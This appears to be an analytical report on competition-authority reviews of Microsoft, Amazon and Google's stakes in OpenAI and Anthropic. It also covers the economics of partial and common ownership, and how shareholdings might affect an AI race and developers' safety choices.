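| Date | Authority | Deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | German Federal Cartel Office | Microsoft and OpenAI | No review: OpenAI had too little business in Germany when Microsoft gained its influence |
| May 2024 | CMA | Microsoft and Mistral | No review: no material influence |
| June 2024 | European Commission | Microsoft and OpenAI | No review: no lasting control |
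| September 2024 | CMA | Microsoft and Inflection | A merger, but no harm to competition |
| September 2024 | European Commission | Microsoft and Inflection | A merger, but outside the Commission's powers |
| September 2024 | CMA | Amazon and Anthropic | No review: Anthropic was too small in Britain |
| November 2024 | CMA | Google and Anthropic | No review: no material influence |
| November 2024 | German Federal Cartel Office | Microsoft and Inflection | A merger, but Inflection had too little business in Germany |
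| March 2025 | CMA | Microsoft and OpenAI | No review: material influence since 2019, but not de facto control |

Only the CMA's Inflection decision assessed whether the deal would harm competition. The CMA treated the staff Microsoft had hired from Inflection, and their know-how, as a business Microsoft had acquired, so hiring a team can count as a merger in Britain. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few British users and was struggling to keep them, and because Inflection's models were not an important source of competition.

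Inflection's sales were too low for an automatic review by the European Commission, so seven EU countries asked the Commission to take the case. That September the EU's highest court ruled, in a dispute over the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission could not take cases from countries that had no power to review the deals themselves. The seven countries then withdrew their requests.

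Britain's CMA gave different reasons for its two decisions on Anthropic. In Amazon's case, it looked only at size. Anthropic's British sales were below the £70 million then required, and the two companies together did not supply a quarter of any relevant British market, so the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence. In Google's case, it found that non-voting shares and a non-exclusive cloud contract did not give Google material influence.

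Anthropic is no longer too small for the CMA to review its deals. The UK revenue threshold rose to £100 million in 2025, but Anthropic would exceed it if Britain accounted for even half a percent of its roughly $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The CMA could probably review a new deal that gave Amazon more influence over Anthropic.

### The CMA's long look at Microsoft and OpenAI

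The CMA began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after Sam Altman returned as chief executive. It suspected that Microsoft's part in his return had raised the company's influence over OpenAI to de facto control. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* shows that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day, but the CMA did the substantive work over the previous 15 months.

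Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied even that. In September 2024 it changed its account and described how Microsoft could put pressure on it through five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted from the published decision. OpenAI was by then negotiating for more freedom from Microsoft, so it had a reason to emphasise Microsoft's power. But the CMA also read both companies' internal documents, which supported much of OpenAI's new account.

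According to the CMA, Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. OpenAI's directors gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal and had little direct contact with it afterwards. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's job offers, but OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition that put the most pressure on the directors. Microsoft influenced the choice of new board members only indirectly, through Altman.

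The CMA found stronger evidence of Microsoft's power in the ordinary running of the partnership. Because OpenAI had to use Azure, it had trouble working with some companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI also discussed with Microsoft a plan to collaborate with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company built its product with OpenAI's public API instead. However, OpenAI reached a deal with Apple, found new investors and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers.

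The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not the power to determine its policy. It based that conclusion largely on recent changes to the partnership. Six weeks before the decision, Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. The case might have been harder to decide a year earlier.

The CMA was also too late to review the influence that Microsoft had gained over OpenAI in 2019. It had not investigated at the time because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain and the industry was young. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new $10 billion investment. The CMA again took no action, reasoning that Microsoft's level of influence had probably not changed. It therefore never reviewed how Microsoft's influence affected competition, although British law allows it to review influence of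 this kind.

Some critics argued that the government's demand for economic growth may have guided the decision, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reports that the campaign group Foxglove also criticised the decision. In January 2025 ministers had replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business. But the German and European authorities had also declined to review the partnership, well before that appointment, and the CMA's evidence fits its conclusion. The CMA also stated that its decision was not a finding "that no competition concerns arise".

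### What the FTC found in the contracts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the same partnerships without having to decide whether they were mergers. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information. Lina Khan, then its chair, wanted to know whether the cloud companies had demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for investing, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024).

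The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, published on 17 January 2025, found examples of most of these. The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. For instance, Anthropic's September 2023 contract required it to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, as much as Amazon had promised to invest at the time.

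Other terms had received less public attention. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own before offering it on its partner's cloud, and could not keep a substantially better version for its own customers. In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives had a right to consult with the developer's executives, and in at least one, the cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. Some of the companies had also considered whether the cloud company might one day buy the developer outright.

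The FTC's staff identified three risks to watch. Cloud companies might give their partners chips that other developers needed. One cloud company had written in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Developers might also find it hard to leave their cloud partners, for technical as well as contractual reasons. OpenAI's public code suggested that it was still moving to Azure 17 months after its first deal with Microsoft. The cloud companies could also see confidential information about developers' models, finances and customers, and might use it to build competing products.

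The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and wrote that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. Two of the five commissioners still supported it only in part. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) sets out their position, and *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore, 2025) describes their objections to the discussion of possible risks. President Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chair three days after the report came out. In August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

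The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* goes further and argues that the report contains no disturbing findings. It is right that the staff found no proof of harm, but they could not have found any, because they had documents from five companies and none from the start-ups or rival cloud companies that the partnerships might have hurt. The report is therefore weak evidence of the contracts' effects, though it is good evidence of what they said in 2024.

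### Why Microsoft gave up its observer's seat

Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. It told OpenAI that the new board had made enough progress to no longer need an observer, but the press reported that Microsoft wanted to reduce scrutiny from competition authorities.

The timing supports the press reports, since the CMA and the FTC were both examining the partnership. Less than two weeks earlier, the European Commission had said it would ask more questions about Microsoft's exclusive rights, although it had found no lasting control. At the same time, Apple backed out of taking a similar seat.

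Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board carried legal risks in Britain and the United States. In Britain it could count as a sign of influence, and the CMA later cited its loss as evidence that Microsoft's influence had limits. In the United States it was unclear whether the ban on shared directors covered observers, since section 8 of the Clayton Act mentions only directors and officers. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department argued, in a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that companies should not be able to avoid the ban by using observers, but no court has settled the question.

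Microsoft previously had a closer link to OpenAI's board through Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. He sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. The non-profit's 2019 and 2021 contracts also let Microsoft appoint a director, but it never did, and the 2023 contract omitted that right.

Microsoft probably lost little by giving up the observer's seat. The FTC noted that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its main partners. Microsoft also kept its contracts, which were the main source of its influence.

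### The forced sale that the Justice Department dropped

The Justice Department came closest to breaking one of these ties. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. That November the department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, which would have included Anthropic.

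Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money, which would help larger competitors, including Google. In March 2025 the department withdrew the request, saying that a ban on such investments could have unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of future ones. It still wanted Google to sell Chrome. Mehta's ruling in September 2025 let Google keep both Chrome and its existing AI stakes.

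The decision was worth a great deal to Google. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so a 14% stake was worth about $8.6 billion. When Anthropic listed 20 months later, Google's stake was worth about $147 billion, though Google had invested roughly another $30 billion by then.

### Did the investments create competitors?

The companies' defenders argue that OpenAI and Anthropic could not have challenged Google, or later Microsoft, without money and chips from large technology companies. The CMA accepts part of this argument, writing that such partnerships can give developers scarce inputs and bring their models to market faster and more widely. The FTC's staff found that developers got discounts on compute.

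Anthropic's success is the best evidence for the defence, because it suggests that Amazon's and Google's investments did not weaken a rival. Anthropic had raised only modest sums before they invested, and it now makes the highest-ranked models and competes with both companies.

But the argument is a better defense of the investments than of their terms. Microsoft could have financed OpenAI without controlling where OpenAI sold its API, and OpenAI kept growing after that restriction ended in April 2026. The FTC's staff pointed out that the cloud companies were by far the developers' largest source of money and compute. That helps explain why the developers needed the deals, but also why they may have had to accept terms they disliked.

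The defence is weaker for recent investments than for those made in 2023. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion from the public in November 2026, so it did not need Google's additional $10 billion to survive. It still needed Google's chips, but it could have rented them without selling Google more shares.

Khan repeated her concerns in the week of Anthropic's listing, telling Axios that Amazon's and Google's stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic's prospectus describes several of these conflicts. However, a conflict of interest does not by itself break competition law, and the FTC brought no case against these partnerships while Khan led it.

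### What was still open in December 2026

The main American investigation known to be open into an AI deal is the Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia's licence-and-hire deal with Groq. The FTC also began a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that reportedly covers its cloud and AI businesses. No lawsuit is known to have followed.

The FTC is also investigating Anthropic in a separate, widening inquiry into AI safety. On 26 October 2026 it demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The inquiry is not known to cover Amazon's or Google's shares in Anthropic.

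In Britain, the CMA has until about March 2027 to review the purchases that Google, Nvidia and others made at Anthropic's listing, if it believes they gave any buyer material influence. Such influence seems unlikely, because all seven buyers together got 2.4% of the company in non-voting shares. The CMA could more plausibly review a future change in a cloud contract.

Donald Harrison of Google sits on the board of SpaceX, which may be a harder case under Section 8, the American ban on shared directors. SpaceX has competed directly with Google's Gemini since it bought xAI in February 2026. The ban would apply if Harrison is legally an officer of Google, or if he represents Google on SpaceX's board, unless the competing sales are small enough for an exemption. Directors generally have a year to leave when a change in a company's business creates such a conflict. If the ban applies to Harrison,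 that year ends in February 2027.

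## Whether owning part of a rival weakens competition

Owning part of a competitor gives a company a reason to compete less hard, because the company gets back some of the profit it loses to that competitor. Economists have understood this since the 1980s, but they disagree about how much it matters in practice. Under reasonable assumptions, Google's stake in Anthropic would raise the price of Gemini by about 1%. Google's contracts with Anthropic probably affect Google's incentives more than its stake does.

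### How a stake changes the owner's prices

*The competitive effects of partial equity interests and joint ventures* (Reynolds and Snapp, 1986) models companies that own part of a competitor without any say in its decisions. Economists call such a stake a silent interest, and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic are close to one. In the model, companies with these stakes produce less and prices rise, even when the stakes are fairly small.

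The owner of a silent interest does best by maximising its own profit plus s times the competitor's profit, where s is the fraction it owns. Suppose it raises its price and loses a customer. Without the stake, it would lose all of its profit on that customer. With the stake, it recovers something if the customer goes to the competitor. For each customer it loses, it recovers on average

s × D × m

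where D is the fraction of lost customers who go to that competitor, and m is the competitor's margin, or profit, on each of them.

This amount works like an extra cost of keeping a customer. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and competitors' prices stay the same, the company passes on half of this cost, raising its price by half of s × D × m. The effect disappears if any of the three numbers is zero. For example, owning part of a company that sells to entirely different customers gives no reason to raise prices.

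*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) extended the analysis to owners that also have some control. If Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic and could set Claude's prices, it could make Claude so expensive that customers switched to Gemini. For every $1 of profit that moved to Gemini, Google would gain $1 and lose only 13 cents on its Anthropic shares. A small stake with full control can therefore be worse for customers than a complete merger, after which Google would bear the full $1 loss. Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic, so they cannot do this unless their contracts give them similar control.

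### Google and Anthropic as a worked example

Take a business that spends $100 a month on Gemini. Google's stake in Anthropic is 13.4%, but the other two numbers in the formula are not public. Assume that a quarter of the customers who leave Gemini switch to Claude and spend the same amount there. Zinner reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so assume that it makes $45 of profit on each $100. Google's added incentive to raise the price is then

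0.134 × 0.25 × $45 = $1.51

and half of that would add about 75 cents to the $100 price. If Google owned all of Anthropic, the incentive would be $11.25, and Google would have a reason to raise Claude's price as well.

The result is proportional to each assumption. If half of the departing customers chose Claude, the incentive would double to $3.02. Anthropic's margin on an additional customer may also be higher than $45, because it commits to much of its compute in advance. If it had already paid for idle capacity, nearly all of the $100 would be profit. With both changes, the incentive would be $6.70 and the price would rise by $3.35, which is noticeable but modest.

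Google also earns money from Claude as a supplier and a seller. Assume that it provides 30% of Claude's compute and earns a 36% margin on it, the same as Google Cloud's overall operating margin in the third quarter of 2026. Assume also that when a customer buys Claude through Google's marketplace, Google keeps $33 of each $100, in line with the rough estimate for all three cloud companies, and spends very little to earn it. Anthropic pays this fee on top of its compute costs, so its profit falls from $45 to $12.

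| Google's gain when $100 of spending moves to Claude | Customer buys from Anthropic | Customer buys through Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Google's share of Anthropic's profit | $6.03 | $1.61 |
| Profit on compute | $5.94 | $5.94 |
| Marketplace fee | None | $33.00 |
| Total | $11.97 | $40.55 |

If one in five customers who switched from Gemini to Claude bought it through Google Cloud, Google would gain an average of $17.69 per switching customer, including $5.15 (29%) from its shares. Since a quarter of the customers Gemini loses switch to Claude, Google would gain an average of $4.42 per lost customer. This incentive would raise Gemini's price by about $2.20, roughly three times the effect of the stake alone.

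The compute income is the least certain part of this estimate. An extra Claude customer brings Google no more compute income until Anthropic needs more capacity than it has already promised to buy. Google also has more demand for its chips than it can meet, so it could rent them to someone else. Without the compute income, the marketplace fee ($6.60) would still be worth more to Google than the shares ($5.15), unless fewer than about 16% of switching customers used Google's marketplace. The three cloud companies' marketplaces together handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales, and customers leaving Gemini are especially likely to have a Google Cloud account already.

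The shares would also matter more if Anthropic had a lot of idle compute, because its profit on each new customer would be much larger. It doesn't have a lot of idle compute in late 2026, but that could change quickly. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its compute bills are largely fixed.

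### Anthropic's own incentives

Anthropic owns no Google shares, so it gains nothing when a Claude customer leaves for Gemini, and Google's stake gives Anthropic no direct reason to charge more. The stake could still have an indirect effect, because if Gemini becomes more expensive, Anthropic can raise its own prices with less risk of losing customers.

The marketplace contracts affect Anthropic more directly. The marketplace fee adds to the cost of each sale, and Anthropic may pass part of it on to customers through higher prices. Google can also see some of the terms on which Anthropic sells Claude through Google's cloud. A secret discount is less useful for winning a large customer if Google quickly learns of it and matches it, so Anthropic may offer fewer discounts. That would weaken competition even if Google owned no shares in Anthropic.

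Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is likewise more important than its stake. Suppose OpenAI also has $45 left from each $100 sale after paying for compute. If Microsoft's revenue share is 20%, as press reports say, Microsoft takes $20 immediately. Its stake of about 25% gives it a claim on another $6.25 of the remaining $25. But the total revenue share is capped. If OpenAI is certain to reach the cap before the payments end in 2030, an extra sale makes those payments arrive sooner but doesn't increase their total.

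### Index funds and common ownership

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, usually in proportion to each company's value, so it owns part of many direct competitors. *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) reports that by 2017 the three largest fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, together held 21% of the average company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Vanguard and BlackRock each own roughly 6% to 9% of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They can also buy shares in Anthropic and SpaceX now that both have listed, but mostly can't buy shares in OpenAI because it is still private.

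Suppose a fund owns 8% of Alphabet and 8% of Microsoft. Google cuts its prices, which raises Alphabet's profit by $300 million and lowers Microsoft's by $500 million. An investor who owns only Alphabet is better off. The fund gains $24 million on Alphabet but loses $40 million on Microsoft, so it would have been better off if Google had left its prices alone.

Economists describe the effect of shared ownership by asking how much a company would value $1 of a competitor's profit if it acted for all its shareholders. If the two companies merged, the value would be $1. Backus and colleagues estimate that for typical companies in the S&P 500, the value rose from about $0.20 in 1980 to $0.70 in 2017. Two competitors can value each other's profit differently. General Mills, for example, might value $1 of Kellogg's profit at $0.60, while Kellogg's might value $1 of General Mills' profit at only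 $0.22, because the two have different shareholders.

These values are much larger than Google's 13.4% of Anthropic, but they affect prices only if managers act on them. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, considers this the weakest part of the theory and says it is not settled how ownership turns into control. The problem is especially clear in AI, where index funds cannot outvote the founders of Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, and so have much voting power only at Microsoft and Amazon.

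Index funds could weaken competition without applying any pressure, because managers often prefer to avoid difficult work and may compete less hard if no large shareholder pushes them. But Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk both have most of their wealth in companies they control, so they have good reason to push those companies to compete. Index funds also own shares in banks, retailers and other companies that buy AI, and expensive AI would reduce those companies' profits.

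### The dispute over airline fares

The best-known evidence that common ownership raises prices comes from American airlines. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) examines fares from 2001 to 2014. It treats each route as a separate market so that it can compare fares on the same route as the airlines' shareholders changed.

To measure common ownership on a route, Azar and colleagues multiply the market shares of each pair of airlines by the value that one airline should place on the other's profit, then add the results for both directions and all pairs. If two airlines each have half of the route and value $1 of the other's profit at $0.40, each direction contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1. The total is 0.2, or 2,000 points on the 10,000-point scale that competition authorities use for market concentration. Under the American merger guidelines of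 2010, a merger was presumed harmful if it added more than 200 points in an already concentrated market. Azar and colleagues found that common ownership added more than ten times that much to the average concentration measure for airlines.

"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" estimated that airline fares were 3–7% higher on the average route than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. That is a large effect in an industry whose average net profit margin was 4% in 2015. Passenger numbers also fell as common ownership rose, so it is unlikely that fares were higher because investors had bought shares where they expected demand to grow.

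The study also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. The purchase combined the two companies' airline shares and increased common ownership more on some routes than on others. BlackRock is unlikely to have bought a whole fund manager because of expected airfares, so comparing fares on these routes is a better test of cause and effect. The results implied that common ownership as a whole had raised fares by 10–12%, and that the purchase alone had raised them by about half a percent.

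Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi argued in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022) that the correlation came from market shares, not ownership. The measure still predicted fares when they kept the real market shares and replaced the ownership data with false data, but not when they kept the real ownership data and held market shares fixed. They also noted that at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied. Azar and colleagues had assumed that shareholders still controlled bankrupt airlines and had a claim on their profits. The correlation was much weaker under other plausible assumptions.

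In *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2022), the original researchers replied that their critics had not really held market shares fixed. Suppose two airlines each have 50% of a route and one leaves. The critics' method would set the departing airline's share to zero but leave the other's at 50%, even though it now has the whole route. Their measure therefore changed with the number of airlines even when ownership didn't. A corrected test, using only changes in ownership between airlines present in both periods, found a larger effect on fares than the original study.

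The reply is convincing on this point, and it removes the critics' main reason for calling the correlation spurious. But it doesn't settle the separate objections about bankruptcy and control, and the corrected test doesn't show how a fund manager gets an airline to charge more on a particular route. The airline evidence makes an effect plausible but doesn't establish that it occurs across the economy.

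### Why breakfast cereal gave a different answer

Backus and colleagues found no such effect in American breakfast cereal, although the four largest producers have about 85% of that market. When they first applied the airline method to cereal, an extra 1,000 points of common ownership was associated with prices 3–4% lower, whereas in airlines it had been associated with fares 2–3% higher. They thought the method was unreliable, partly because it assumes that competitors sell identical products, so they did not conclude that common ownership makes cereal cheaper.

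They then built a more detailed test from sales data for 2007 to 2017. They estimated how readily shoppers switch between cereals and used this to calculate the profit margin each producer would choose under different theories of its behaviour. Subtracting that margin from the actual price gives the production cost each theory implies. If a theory is right, the implied cost should not depend on things that affect margins but not costs. For instance, the price of rice should not affect the implied cost of making Wheaties, which contains no rice.

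The theory that each producer maximises only its own profit fitted the data best. The test rejected the idea that producers acted on 30% or more of the incentive from common ownership, but it could not rule out a weaker response. Two companies' margins also differed from what the common ownership theory predicts. Kellogg's should have competed hard because a foundation with few other investments owned a large part of it, but its margins were relatively high. Quaker Oats, a division of the widely held company Pepsi, should have had high margins but had low ones.

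Both studies leave doubt about whether managers act on what their shareholders own elsewhere. Much of that doubt doesn't apply to Google's stake in Anthropic, because Google owns the shares itself and also sets Gemini's prices. But the managers who set those prices may still ignore Anthropic's profits, especially if their targets depend only on Google's sales. If they acted on 30% of the incentive, the 75-cent effect in the example would fall to about 23 cents.

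### When shared ownership can increase research

A stake in a competitor may affect research differently from prices, because a discovery can help companies that didn't pay for it. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) models competitors that own parts of each other, or share owners, and spend money on research to cut their costs. In the model, the effect of this ownership depends mainly on how far discoveries spread from one company to another.

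| How much discoveries spread | Effect of more shared ownership on research | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Falls | Falls |
| Moderately | Rises | Falls |
| Widely | Rises | Rises |

Suppose a $1 billion research project would earn Google $950 million. Google would normally reject it. But if the discovery spread and also earned Anthropic $500 million, Google's 13.4% share of that would be worth $67 million. Google's total return would then be $1.017 billion, making the project worthwhile.

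Now suppose another $1 billion project would earn Google $1.05 billion but take $500 million of profit from Anthropic. Google would lose $67 million on its Anthropic shares, reducing its return to $983 million, less than the project's cost. The stake would therefore give Google a reason to cancel research it would otherwise have done.

Important AI discoveries have spread widely. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. But the leading developers now publish much less about their best models, so new discoveries may spread less easily than the transformer did.

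Even where shared ownership increases research, consumers do not always benefit. In the middle case, companies invest more but sell less. An earlier version of the paper, López and Vives (2017), found that the case for shared ownership is much weaker if the aim is to help consumers rather than to maximise the total benefit to consumers and companies.

Shared ownership may also discourage companies from entering a market. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) found that it usually reduces entry and leaves too few competitors, though it can help when producing at large scale is much cheaper than at small scale. AI could fit that exception because training a model costs a great deal, while serving each additional customer costs much less. Amazon owns parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has less reason than a company without those stakes to build a competitor to Claude or ChatGPT. It still develops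 its own models, so the stakes haven't kept it out of the market, but nobody outside Amazon knows whether it would have spent more without them.

### The record on AI prices and release dates

Researchers have much less to compare in AI than in airlines. The airline study used fares from many routes over 14 years. There are only a few leading AI developers, they sell the same models worldwide, and the technology has changed greatly since Google and Microsoft first invested. Large customers also negotiate private discounts, so published prices are an incomplete record.

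Published prices rule out a general collapse of competition. Stanford HAI calculated that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million word fragments in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. The cheapest such model was one of Google's, although Google by then owned at least a tenth of Anthropic. But a 1% price increase caused by Google's stake would be impossible to see when prices fell more than 99% in two years.

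The comparison is also weak evidence about the best models, which have fewer competitors. Anthropic charged $3 per million word fragments of input for its mid-range Sonnet model in March 2024 and the same for a much better version in September 2025. Customers were getting more for their money, though a sceptic could take the constant price as a sign of weak competition. Google's stake could have affected Anthropic's price only indirectly, through a higher price for Gemini.

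In principle, Google's stake in Anthropic could also make it slower to release a model that would take customers from Claude. The incentive is small, because Google would lose only about 13 cents on its shares for each dollar of profit it took from Anthropic. The long delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the stake slows releases. Contracts can affect release dates much more directly. The FTC, for example, found terms that tied a developer's launches to its partner's cloud.

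### Access to models and chips

OpenAI provides the clearest evidence that contracts affect competition more than shares do. When Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in April 2026, OpenAI could sell its API through Amazon. Microsoft's stake had hardly changed, so it cannot be the reason customers had more choice.

Amazon and Google have not used their stakes to keep Claude off competing clouds. In 2026, Anthropic described Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. This is good evidence against exclusion, but a widely available model can still cost more than it would with stronger competition.

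There is no public case of Amazon, Google or Microsoft refusing compute to one developer to help another that it partly owned. SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic and develops models that compete with Claude, but it rents chips to Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Evidently, a company may supply chips to a competitor in return for high rent, even when neither owns part of the other.

Companies without such ties also sometimes refuse to supply each other. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the coding start-up Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Neither company owned part of the other. If OpenAI had been a large shareholder in Anthropic, OpenAI would have borne part of the lost revenue, but Anthropic's incentive to cut off access would have been the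 same.

A cloud company's stake in one developer is more likely to harm developers it has no stake in. If Google had one batch of chips left, it would earn rent from any customer, but renting them to Anthropic could also increase the value of Google's stake in Anthropic. A start-up might therefore have to pay more than Anthropic for the same chips, or go without. A general chip shortage would affect start-ups in much the same way without favouritism, and telling the two causes apart would require the cloud companies' records of whom they turned away and why.

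## Whether ownership affects the speed and safety of the race

A company that owns part of a rival loses less if the rival develops AGI first, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety to win. In the best-known model of such a race, however, stakes of the size that Google and Amazon hold make only a modest difference. Who controls a developer and whether it is able to wait matter more than these stakes.

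### How competition can reduce safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

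A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. They choose the same safety level s, so each has a 50% chance of winning. One team then considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

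s = μ / 2e

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

If μ and e are both 1, each of the two teams chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If μ stays at 1 and enmity (e) falls to 0.8, the chance drops to 37.5%, and at 0.5 or below the teams take every precaution. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because ability then matters more relative to risk-taking. Adding competitors increases it. With five teams and both values at 1, the 2 in the formula becomes a 5, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. These percentages are based on invented values of μ and e, so they are useful for comparing situations but are not forecasts.

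### Adding a stake in the rival

Armstrong and colleagues did not include shareholdings, but adding one is easy. Suppose one team owns 13.4% of the other, as Google does of Anthropic, and μ and enmity (e) are otherwise 1. When its rival wins, the owner gets 13.4% of the prize instead of nothing, so its enmity falls to 0.866. The rival owns no part of the owner, so its enmity stays at 1.

With these values, the owner's safety level in the model rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The rival's also rises, to about 0.54, because it now faces a less aggressive competitor. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 45%.

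That probably overstates the effect of shareholdings, because companies do not compete only for money. OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from controlling AGI, and dividends would not have compensated them for failing. If money cannot compensate for half of the owner's loss, the stake reduces the chance of disaster only to about 48%. Personal rivalry also matters. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the intense competition between Anthropic and OpenAI, which now both have Amazon and Microsoft as shareholders.

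The result is different if the teams know each other's capabilities. The more capable team then always wins, but it has to limit its caution so that the other team can't overtake it by taking more risk. The leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the *trailing* team's enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.20. If the trailing team owns 13.4% of the leader, it rises to 0.23. Google's stake would therefore make Anthropic slightly safer while Anthropic is ahead, but would not affect safety if Google took the lead.

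This version is closer to the real industry, where the leading models' scores are public. It is also more dangerous. With two teams and both μ and e set to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% instead of 50%, and Google's stake would reduce it only to about 64%. In the model, an investment that also let the investor see its rival's progress could do more harm than good. In practice, most of that information is public even when the companies have not invested in each other.

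### Where real companies differ

Real developers have not been competing for a single prize. The leading developer has changed often, and companies that trail still earn billions of dollars, so they lose less than they would in the model. This could change if AI automates AI research and a small lead starts to grow quickly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to that point. It also says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

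Safety practices also do not always slow a developer down or drive away customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then usually became more interested in the same practices. But he concedes that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions.

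Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster harms every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. That may be right for a catastrophe that kills millions. A smaller accident would mostly hurt the company responsible, through lawsuits and lost customers, so each developer has more reason to be careful than in the model.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however large, would not make everyone slow down. Companies normally delay an irreversible investment when a mistake would be very costly, but the fear of coming second makes waiting less attractive. In the paper's model, the competitors race anyway, because the catastrophe would hit them whoever caused it.

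Finally, the model treats each team as one person with one aim, while real developers have founders, directors, shareholders and lenders who may disagree about whether to wait.

### Who could make a developer slow down

| Who | What they could do | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Founders with voting control, such as Musk, Zuckerberg and Liang | Order a delay, whatever other shareholders want | Very little, but nobody can make them do it |
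| Alphabet, as DeepMind's parent | Stop a training run or give its chips to another team | Search and Google Cloud need better Gemini models |
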